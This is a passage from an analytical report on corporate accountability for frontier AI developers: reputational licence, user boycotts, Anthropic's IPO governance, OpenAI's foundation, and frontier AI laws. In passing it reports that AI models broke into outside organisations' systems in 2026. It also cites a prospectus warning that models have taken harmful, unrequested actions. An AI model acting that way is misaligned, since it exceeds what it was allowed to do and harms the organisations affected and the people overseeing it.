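The fraud results are good evidence that reputation can matter more than fines. Karpoff and colleagues thought the results strengthened the case against the heavier penalties for fraud that Congress introduced in 2002. But every company in their sample had faced action by the US authorities, and the researchers had no solid information on how many companies get away with fraud. The results therefore don't show how well markets punish misconduct that no regulator investigates. Event studies also require a share price, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private when their models broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026.

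### The reputational licence

Even a company with loyal customers needs the wider public's acceptance to operate without obstruction. This acceptance is its reputational licence, more often called its social licence. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, studied how this works at 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Pulp was a demanding test because the mills made money only intermittently and their managers had to fight for any environmental spending. In one of about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others, a manager said, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist."

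Most of the mills did more than the law required. One spent $13 million to control its smell, though it had no legal obligation to, and complaints fell from at least 300 a year to about 50. At nine North American mills, discharges of the two main water pollutants averaged 38% and 36% of the permitted limits.

Neighbours cannot fine a mill, so they have to act through others who have power over it, by objecting to its next permit, complaining to the regulator, suing, or persuading customers to boycott it. Gunningham and colleagues therefore describe a company as having legal, social and economic licences, which strengthen or weaken each other. Public pressure was strongest where the law gave people information and a right to use it. In New Zealand, a law that let residents challenge permits led to 169 submissions about a single mill and made managers much more willing to listen. In British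 Columbia, mills worked to stay off the provincial government's published list of polluters.

Public pressure also depended on what people could notice. The researchers compared two mills in the same US state, under the same laws and regulators. The cleaner one stood on a city waterfront, in full view of office workers and several environmental groups. The dirtier one had a more profitable owner than most mills, but it was the main employer in a remote company town. Managers at another mill, beside a busy highway, worried about a plume that was 99.5% water because thousands of motorists saw it every day.

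AI developers have a similar incentive to deal with problems the public can see. A chatbot that insults people will quickly make the news, but a model's ability to help design a pathogen may go unnoticed until someone uses it. The pulp mills did eventually reduce an invisible danger, dioxin, a toxic by-product of bleaching with chlorine. But they did so after scientists found it in shellfish near the mills in 1988, when the public already feared it. Dioxin was also in nappies and coffee filters, so customers had reason to worry about their own exposure.

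During the dioxin campaign, Greenpeace organised a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany, and German buyers began asking Canadian mills for chlorine-free pulp. One Canadian exporter cut its chlorinated discharges below those of the other mills in its province. Most American mills in the study exported little and did worse. So customers can put pressure on a foreign producer that their own government can't regulate, provided the producer needs their money. But the boycott wasn't the only source of pressure. In 1991, British Columbia passed a rule requiring mills to eliminate these discharges by the end of 2002, and the highest level at any mill in the province fell from 6 kilograms per ton in 1991 to about 0.7 in 1998.

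Frontier developers also need foreign customers, but people in poorer countries have less leverage over them. Zhao, Lu and Lin (2022), in *Promoting Corporate Extraterritorial Sustainable Responsibility through the Lens of Social Licence*, consider how multinationals treat communities abroad. They think voluntary responsibility is very unlikely to solve the worst problems by itself, and want companies to seek local acceptance, backed by home-country laws that apply abroad.

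Some of the mills also found that cutting pollution early could hurt them financially. Champion spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and cut chlorinated discharges far below the limits that federal rules later set. Then pulp prices fell while the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999. A Canadian firm invested early in chlorine-free pulp, found that customers would not pay extra for it, lost money and replaced its managing director. Gunningham and colleagues concluded that investors and lenders discourage very costly measures of this kind unless regulation forces competitors to spend the same. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

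Smaller companies feel even less pressure. Interviews at 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, reported in *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, suggested that this pressure was generally weak and that ordinary regulation remained essential. The largest AI developers are famous enough to attract campaigners, but an obscure company that releases a dangerous open-weight model might not be.

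Several groups can act against an AI developer that loses their approval. Users can delete its app, and communities can oppose its data centres. Staff can leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Officials can cancel contracts or open investigations, and foreign governments objected when xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real people. These groups have different aims and do not always want safer models.

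### What happened when users left ChatGPT

The clearest case of users punishing an AI developer came in early 2026. On 27 February, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, which had just dropped Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits on military use. The next day, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% from the day before (Sensor Tower, 2026). From then until 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous month. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% on 28 February (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Anthropic's Claude went to the top of the US app charts.

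This pressure changed what OpenAI did. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We shouldn’t have rushed to get this out on Friday", and announced plans to amend the contract to bar the Pentagon from using the company's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He acted within days, faster than a legislature could have.

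The change was limited, because OpenAI kept the deal and the promise about surveillance did not protect its users outside the United States. The dispute was also unusually well suited to market discipline, since the deal was public and easy to understand, Claude was free to download, and many users could imagine the government spying on them. None of this applies when a developer quietly leaves out a test.

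The longer-term effect is harder to see. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the lasting benefit to Anthropic's business unclear at the time. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's market share had fallen to 46.4% by 31 May, its lowest ever, from more than 50% at the start of the year. The Pentagon deal may not be the only cause, since ChatGPT's share had been 65.3% in December 2024 and was already falling. ChatGPT also still had 1.1 billion monthly users, and its share could fall even while its user count grew if rivals grew faster.

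Claude grew from 60 million to 245 million users in five months, according to *ChatGpt's market share falls below 50%, competitors advance* (John, 2026). But Gemini added far more users, growing from 326 million to 662 million in a few months, which the article credits to its integration with Google's other products. InternetUA adds that ChatGPT had started showing advertisements, which 17% of its daily users were seeing by May, and that analysts attribute Claude's success to its reputation as a tool for getting work done. OpenAI probably lost some users over the Pentagon deal, but these figures don't show how many.

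An organised boycott, QuitGPT, followed. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that, by the campaign's own count, 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT by June, about 0.06% of its monthly users. Some of them may not have cancelled. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $168 million a year, a third of the cost of the delay in the example.

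The campaign also had mixed aims. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes worries about OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. Everything-PR's account focuses on political donations by the company's president, Greg Brockman, including $25 million to a group that supports Trump and $25 million to one that campaigns against AI regulation. A developer could try to win back critics of such donations by stopping them, without changing its safety testing.

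Users may even reward a company for its principles while it is relaxing its safety rules. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause in the same month that its refusal of the Pentagon's terms made Claude the most downloaded app in the country. Mainly specialists debated the dropped promise, which is understandable because very few people have time to read a safety framework.

### Do business customers care more about trust?

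Defenders of market discipline might say that business customers matter more than consumers. A bank that puts a model into its payment systems has far more at stake than someone using one to plan a holiday. It employs people to check its suppliers, and it can ask for test results, prompt notice of incidents, compensation and a right to end the contract. A developer that depends on such customers should therefore guard its reputation carefully.

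The fraud study gives this argument some support. Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, meaning expectations that customers and suppliers hold but cannot fully write down. A business that buys an AI model relies on many of these, expecting the developer to keep its data private, warn it of faults, and avoid changes to the model that break its software. Anthropic's customers also seem willing to pay, since John reports that 13% of Claude's users do, the highest rate in the industry.

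However, customers' trust in a developer depends on more than whether its models are safe for outsiders. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its data or make expensive mistakes, and developers have good commercial reasons to provide one. The bank has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Business customers in the pulp industry, too, usually paid more for a cleaner product only if it lowered their own costs.

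Business customers may have more reason to worry about a careless company in AI than in the pulp industry, even if its products have never harmed them, because almost any business could be the victim of a cyberattack. But each customer would bear the whole cost of switching and receive only a tiny part of the benefit, since a single cancelled contract won't make the developer change.

The behavior of large buyers in 2026 is not very encouraging. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on its classified systems. The Pentagon, one of the most powerful customers in the world, had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It was punishing the company for keeping its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

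Hale (2026), in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*, reported in October that the two companies wanted to rely less on other firms' AI. Both make their own models, so this is weak evidence that they thought Claude unsafe. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, writes that other American companies have chosen open-weight models, mostly Chinese, to save money and to protect themselves against possible competition from the frontier developers. Market discipline would require customers to reject developers because they are unsafe, but the reported reasons here are price and independence.

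We can't tell from a few prominent cases what thousands of ordinary businesses do. A better test would be to compare how many business customers renewed their contracts before and after the hacking incidents of summer 2026, both for developers whose models had broken into outside systems and for those whose models had not. If the first group lost noticeably more customers, the argument about trust would look much stronger.

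Insurers could in principle help hold developers accountable. An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to ask about the skipped test and charge more if it dislikes the answer. A business customer's insurer could likewise refuse to cover the use of a badly tested model. But a liability policy covers only what the developer legally owes. If the law would never make the developer in the example pay the outsiders' $50 billion, its insurer has no reason to price that risk. The insurer could also exclude catastrophes from the policy, which would remove its incentive to discourage the most serious accidents.

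### Data centres, polls and a public statement

Communities near data centres have leverage over AI developers because training and running models takes land, water and a great deal of electricity, and local opposition can delay construction for a long time. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes campaigns in a growing number of countries over utility bills, water shortages and environmental damage. American lawmakers have proposed a federal moratorium on some new data centres until their effects have been assessed.

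Local opposition to data centres is probably the closest thing in AI to the pressure on pulp mills, and it has similar weaknesses. Residents often say that companies consult them and then ignore them. In Europe, technology companies successfully lobbied for legal provisions that prevent local people, researchers and journalists from seeing how much energy and water an individual data centre uses. British Columbia, by contrast, published its list of polluters.

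IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, enforceable contracts in which a company promises things like local jobs, infrastructure and environmental protection in return for local support. Where residents have enough bargaining power, these agreements do change what a company does, but not how it tests its models. A town might reasonably accept a data centre in return for a new water system, and the model that runs there could still be dangerous to people on another continent. A long enough delay might give a developer more time for testing, but the developer might equally rush the tests to catch up.

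Polls suggest Americans want much more caution in AI development than they are getting. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development.

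Such majorities are rare in American politics. But supporting strict rules in a poll requires no sacrifice, and a person can consistently want those rules while using ChatGPT every day. One person who gives up a useful product gains almost no extra safety, while a law would bind every developer at once. The polls are therefore better evidence that people support legislation than that they will boycott unsafe developers. Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

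Specialists have tried to damage a developer's reputation more directly. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement criticised Anthropic for warning about AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's dropped promise to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

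Because the statement came before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, it had a chance of reaching investors as well as customers. In early December it was too soon to know whether it would change what the company did. Anthropic was an obvious target because it had presented itself as the careful developer and made a promise that people could accuse it of abandoning. A rival that had never promised to pause would have been harder to shame. The statement might therefore also lead companies to make vaguer promises, if they conclude that specific ones are dangerous to make.

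Distrust can even protect developers from oversight. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, endorsed a possible pause in AI development after the hacking incidents. According to Olson, the idea quickly met opposition. Some critics suspected that the leading companies wanted to freeze their lead or write rules that would keep competitors out. Others objected that METR, which Anthropic had suggested as an independent evaluator, had too many personal and financial ties to the company. These concerns were fair to raise, but the companies' bad reputation made it harder to agree on anyone to supervise them.

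### How competition rewards speed

The ease of switching that let users leave ChatGPT in February also makes every delay more expensive, because customers can move to a rival the same day it releases a better model. Suppose this raised the cost of waiting in the earlier example from $500 million to $1 billion. The developer would then release at any accident risk below 20%, instead of 10%, although the accident would be just as bad.

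Market discipline can work against safety even when nobody wants an unsafe product. Customers notice right away when a model is faster or cleverer, but they rarely notice the benefits of caution because they rarely hear about accidents that were avoided. A developer that delays a release for safety is certain to lose sales, while a competitor that releases first may do very well for years before it has an accident, if it ever has one.

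A joint pause would remove much of this problem, which helps explain why four competitors could endorse one when none had been willing to stop for long alone. But American officials have their own reasons to prefer rapid development. Austin recounts that in September, before inviting the companies to sign the voluntary accord, Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against them if they tried to slow AI development.

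## Can shareholders hold an AI developer to account?

Shareholders supply a company's capital, and in an ordinary company they elect the board, which hires and fires the chief executive. This gives them more direct power than customers or protesters have. To make a developer safer, though, they need enough power to change what it does and a reason to use that power to protect people outside the company.

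Many shareholders have no such reason. In the earlier example of a delayed release, waiting would have cost the developer $500 million and saved it an expected $100 million. Its shareholders bear the cost and receive the savings, so someone who owned shares only in that developer would want it to release the model without waiting. Giving such investors more votes would make the accident more likely. A developer that ignores its shareholders may therefore be safer than one that obeys them, depending on who controls it instead.

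### Voting, proposing and selling

Suppose shareholders learn that the developer skipped its safety test. They can vote against the directors responsible or nominate others. If each share carries one vote and most investors are angry enough, they can replace the board and, through it, the chief executive. They usually have to wait for the annual meeting and pay for a campaign.

A shareholder can also put a proposal to the meeting, such as a request for a yearly report on which tests the company ran. Most proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore one that passes. Directors who do that risk being voted out at the next election, but only if the shareholders who object have enough votes.

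Selling shares is easier, but it takes no money from the company, because the buyer pays the seller. A lower share price hurts the developer later, when it wants to raise more money or pay staff in shares. The seller also gives up any vote, probably to someone who cares less about the test.

### Suing directors for failed oversight

Shareholders can sue directors who neglect their duty to oversee the company. The leading cases come from Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are incorporated. In one of them, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

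*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, summarises the resulting rule. A board must maintain systems to monitor the risks that are "mission-critical" to the business, and failing even to try breaches the duty of loyalty. Classing this failure as disloyalty matters because a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

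According to the presentation, verdicts in product cases are making user safety mission-critical for technology companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenager, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. These sums are small for both companies, but once a jury has found a design unreasonably dangerous, directors can't easily treat the danger as an ordinary business risk.

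In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the plaintiffs allege, much as in the invented case, that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so it could launch before a competitor. Users' families can sue over the harm itself, but shareholders would have to show that the directors had no working system for hearing about such decisions, or that they heard and did nothing.

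That case is hard to win, because the duty requires directors to be attentive but leaves the decision to them. Directors who received a report on the skipped test, discussed it and released the model anyway would probably be safe. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the company, and a hospital attacked using the model would get nothing.

### Suing over misleading statements

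Investors can also sue if a company misled them and they lost money when the truth came out. Claims about checkable statements are the most likely to succeed. A court allowed a claim over General Motors' statement that its Cruise robotaxis had taken the "human out of the loop", because remote operators were stepping in every four or five miles. It dismissed claims over the phrase "fully autonomous". A claim over Tesla's phrase "absurdly safe" also failed, because courts treat such phrases as sales talk that no sensible investor relies on. According to the same presentation, the largest settlement in an AI securities case by mid-2026 was $30 million, paid by Cerence, which had overstated how widely carmakers used its voice software.

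By this standard, the hypothetical developer made a mistake when it wrote that it "followed its framework", because that is a factual claim that fifteen employees know is false. Writing "We take safety extremely seriously" would have carried much less legal risk. Investors would still need to show that the claim mattered to them and that they lost money because of it, so they could recover nothing if the share price never moved, however dangerous the model was.

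These suits therefore encourage accuracy more than caution. A company can satisfy the law by disclosing a danger and carrying on, or sometimes by disclosing very little. Meta's whole 2025 risk warning about AI was one sentence, to the effect that its AI projects might fail and hurt the business.

### What buyers of Anthropic's shares can decide

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each by the time the offering closed the next day. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the public bought about 6% of it.

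The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), divides the company's stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors, currently four of seven | No |
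| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

Shareholders elect the other three directors and decide shareholder proposals by general vote. If the founders agree, they win every such vote, by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every other shareholder opposes them. Selling more shares to the public doesn't change this. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome".

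The founders' majority is larger in practice because they also own ordinary shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each. That is nearly 1.7 billion shares for all seven founders, more than the public bought in the offering.

Ordinary shareholders could decide votes in two situations. First, if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a majority of Class A would win. Second, the special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust, whose share has no expiry date, would still choose the rest. Even then, shareholders could not quickly replace the board,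 because it would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, as Reuters explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

An investor who bought Anthropic shares in November, whether to make the company more careful or to get it to take more risks, can therefore only ask questions, sell or sue.

### The public benefit duty

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

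Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Twitter to illustrate the difference. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), he told the Associated Press that Elon Musk's offer was so far above the company's estimated value that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public as well.

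If Anthropic's directors delayed a model for safety and the share price fell, this duty would give them a good defence against angry investors. But it allows them to be careful without requiring it. They could also argue that releasing quickly serves humanity, since it pays for safety research and keeps less careful companies from leading. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

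Delaware law lets shareholders sue to enforce the balancing duty if together they own 2% of the company or, when it is listed, shares worth $2 million. At the offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 Anthropic shares, which many investment funds could easily afford. Shareholders would probably lose, though, because the law protects a balancing decision by informed directors with no conflict of interest unless no sensible person could approve of it. People harmed by a model can't bring such a suit unless they hold enough shares.

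There is very little experience to draw on. The other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, and none builds anything as dangerous. A company can also give up the status, as Musk's xAI did after about a year.

### Who can overrule the trust?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust should have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, though one seat was empty when the company filed its final prospectus. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without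 limit.

The trustees' main power is choosing directors, and they need an additional approval for one of the four seats. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so any such power can't extend to ordinary business. Trustees who disliked a planned release would normally have to persuade the directors or replace them.

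Investors used to be able to override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its designers explained in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this took a supermajority of stockholders, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. In June, Fortune (2026) was still reporting that such a majority could end the trust.

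The listing seems to have moved this power from investors to insiders. In the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). This may improve safety, because employees are the people most likely to know that someone skipped a test. But many of them own shares whose value depends on the next release.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. None of the four trustees made a career in AI research, which supports his view. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose current members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

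It is also unclear whether a decision to release a dangerous model would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit rule requiring this, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character and notes that the founders helped choose the first ones.

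### Pressure from people without votes

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, counted before the last shares in the offering, but neither has a general vote. They and other suppliers have contracts with the company instead. Zinner reports that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. He adds that these terms don't prove any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

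Anthropic's spending commitments may matter more than anyone's votes. On 30 September it had about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months. Its revenue in the previous quarter was $17 billion. The $117 billion it expects to net from selling shares would cover the first year of commitments, so it could afford a delay of a few months. A pause of several years would be much harder, because payments would continue while its older models lost customers to competitors' newer models.

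Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Nobody can do that yet. The first disappointing quarter after a safety test reveals a danger will provide evidence, but only if outsiders learn what the safety test found.

### What the prospectus discloses about safety

Anthropic devoted about 69,800 words of its 240,000-word prospectus to risks. The first risk it listed was that its models will act in unintended or misaligned ways, as they have before, including by taking harmful actions that nobody requested. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning that few companies have ever given investors about their own product.

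The law helps to explain the length. People who buy shares in a US public offering can sue over important false statements or omissions in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them, so the company has an obvious reason to list every danger. The same law makes the prospectus better evidence than a blog post, because a false statement in it could be very expensive.

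In a letter accompanying the prospectus, Anthropic's founders reserve the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if this puts them at a competitive disadvantage. They cite a model they held back from wide release because of its hacking abilities, which did cost Anthropic sales, at least for a while. But reserving the option doesn't commit the company to using it. Mowshowitz infers that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to the company, but won't slow frontier development unless the whole industry does.

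He also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and that it treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his account, the company's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. An investor worried about safety might find that more important than the rest of the risk section, because it suggests the business depends on something the company warns about.

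Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that job losses, rogue agents and catastrophes appear in the prospectus only as possible costs to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of workers losing their skills because of it. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the harms to other people, covering, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

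It's a little unfair to criticize this prospectus for informing investors, since that is its purpose. Some of Chakravorti's examples, such as a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands, also had nothing to do with Anthropic. But his proposal has a basis in law. A Delaware public benefit corporation must already report to its shareholders, at least every two years, on how it has served its public purpose and the people it affects. Anthropic's reports so far describe its efforts more than their results, and the law doesn't require it to report to anyone other than shareholders.

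### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors had no financial stake in it. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 employees protested, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the board fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety.

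OpenAI's board had clear legal authority to remove Sam Altman and no obligation to please investors, but it still failed to keep him out. Without the employees and Microsoft's computing power, the board would have controlled very little. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty if they used their four board seats to remove a popular founder.

In October 2025, after about a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company, Microsoft owns about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. Under the agreement with California, the foundation appoints and can remove every director, a power that 26% of the votes would not normally guarantee. OpenAI's other shareholders therefore have even less say over its board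 than Anthropic's shareholders have over theirs.

The agreement also lets the foundation's safety and security committee require changes to safety procedures, and even halt the release of a model that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Frazier found no equally explicit rule at Anthropic. In the invented case, such a committee could have told the developer to run the test before releasing anything.

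But somebody has to tell the committee first. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses the risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." To reduce the overlap, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

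The attorneys general in this arrangement own no shares and answer to the public. They could extract conditions from OpenAI because its assets had belonged to a charity. The same method would be hard to use with Anthropic, Meta or Google, which were never charities. The conditions on OpenAI may not be permanent. Harvard's Jesse Fried told Fortune it wouldn't surprise him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement so that it could list at a good price.

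Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's original mission. His suit, *Musk v. Altman*, relied on the law of charitable purpose, directors' duties and corporate control, not any law about AI. The attorney general normally enforces a charity's purpose, and members of the public can't. Few people who object to a developer's conduct have Musk's money or his history with the company, and a rival's reasons for suing may have little to do with safety.

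### Founder control at Alphabet and Meta

Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a trust or foundation above its board. Their founders keep control through shares with ten votes each, while ordinary voting shares have one. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's. No shareholder proposal on AI can pass at either company unless the founders allow it.

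When insiders hold most of a company's votes, the headline result of a shareholder vote can mislead. Suppose insiders hold 60% of the votes and oppose a proposal for a report on AI risks, which receives 20% of all votes. The company can truthfully report that 80% of the votes went against the proposal, even though half of the outsiders' votes supported it. Support among outsiders is the percentage of all votes cast in favour divided by the percentage that outsiders hold, assuming that every insider voted no and everyone else voted.

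A high vote among outside shareholders can embarrass a board, but Zuckerberg would still choose Meta's directors. He could also delay a model for a year, and no investor could stop him. Founder control makes a company's safety depend on the founder's judgement, which may be better or worse than the market's. Anthropic's structure differs from Meta's mainly in that the trust chooses most of the directors and seven people have to agree on how to use the founders' votes.

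Investors keep accepting these terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Investors who want good returns have had little reason to insist on a vote. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

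### Do investors who own the whole market have a reason to care?

Pension funds and index funds often own a small part of almost every listed company. If one company harms the others, such an investor loses money on its shares in them. Some scholars of corporate governance therefore expect these "universal owners" to oppose conduct that is profitable for one company but costly for the rest of the market.

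The argument works in theory. Suppose an investor owns 1% of every listed company, including the developer in the earlier example, and half of the outsiders' $50 billion loss would fall on listed companies. An accident would then cost listed companies $30 billion, including the developer's own $5 billion. Avoiding a 2% chance of that loss is worth $600 million to them, and the delay costs $500 million. The investor's 1% share of the $100 million difference is a gain of $1 million from waiting, whereas someone with 1% of the developer alone would lose $4 million. If some of the developer's lost sales went to listed rivals, the whole-market investor would gain more, because it owns them too.

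The result depends on who bears the losses. If less than $20 billion of the outsiders' losses fell on listed companies, the investor would prefer the release. Harm to a public hospital, or to families in a country with no stock market, would hardly affect the value of the investor's portfolio. The investor also owns the businesses that would use the new model, and if it made them much more profitable, the investor would lose those gains during a delay as well. In that case, owning the whole market could give the investor a reason to want AI sooner.

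Even when caution would benefit a fund financially, a gain of $1 million is almost nothing to a fund that would need hundreds of billions of dollars to own 1% of the market. It might not pay for the staff to find out which tests each developer had run. Fund managers also usually vote the shares, and they earn fees on the money they manage, so they would keep only a small part of any gain.

The largest index-fund managers come closest to owning the whole market, but their voting doesn't fit the theory well. In recent years they have opposed most environmental and social proposals at American companies, even though people have made the whole-market argument about climate change for much longer than about AI. The managers often say that the proposals are too prescriptive or that the company already does what is proposed. Sometimes that is true, so voting against a proposal doesn't prove that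 a fund is indifferent to the danger. But an investor who expected one company to damage thousands of others would presumably also vote against its directors, and these managers rarely do that over harm to outsiders.

Large fund managers also have legal reasons to be careful. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. Funds that pressed all the leading AI developers to slow down together could expect a similar accusation. And an index fund can't readily sell a developer it considers reckless, because it has promised its investors to hold whatever is in the index.

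## What do the laws on frontier AI require, and have they been enforced?

Legislatures can order a frontier developer to run a safety test, while customers, neighbours and shareholders can only put pressure on it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all approved laws aimed at the companies that train the most capable models. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The EU's rules are a chapter of its AI Act and apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks.

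| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
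| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | A summary of the training data |
| What they must report to officials | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents, if the model poses systemic risk |
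| Who enforces | The Attorney General | The Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
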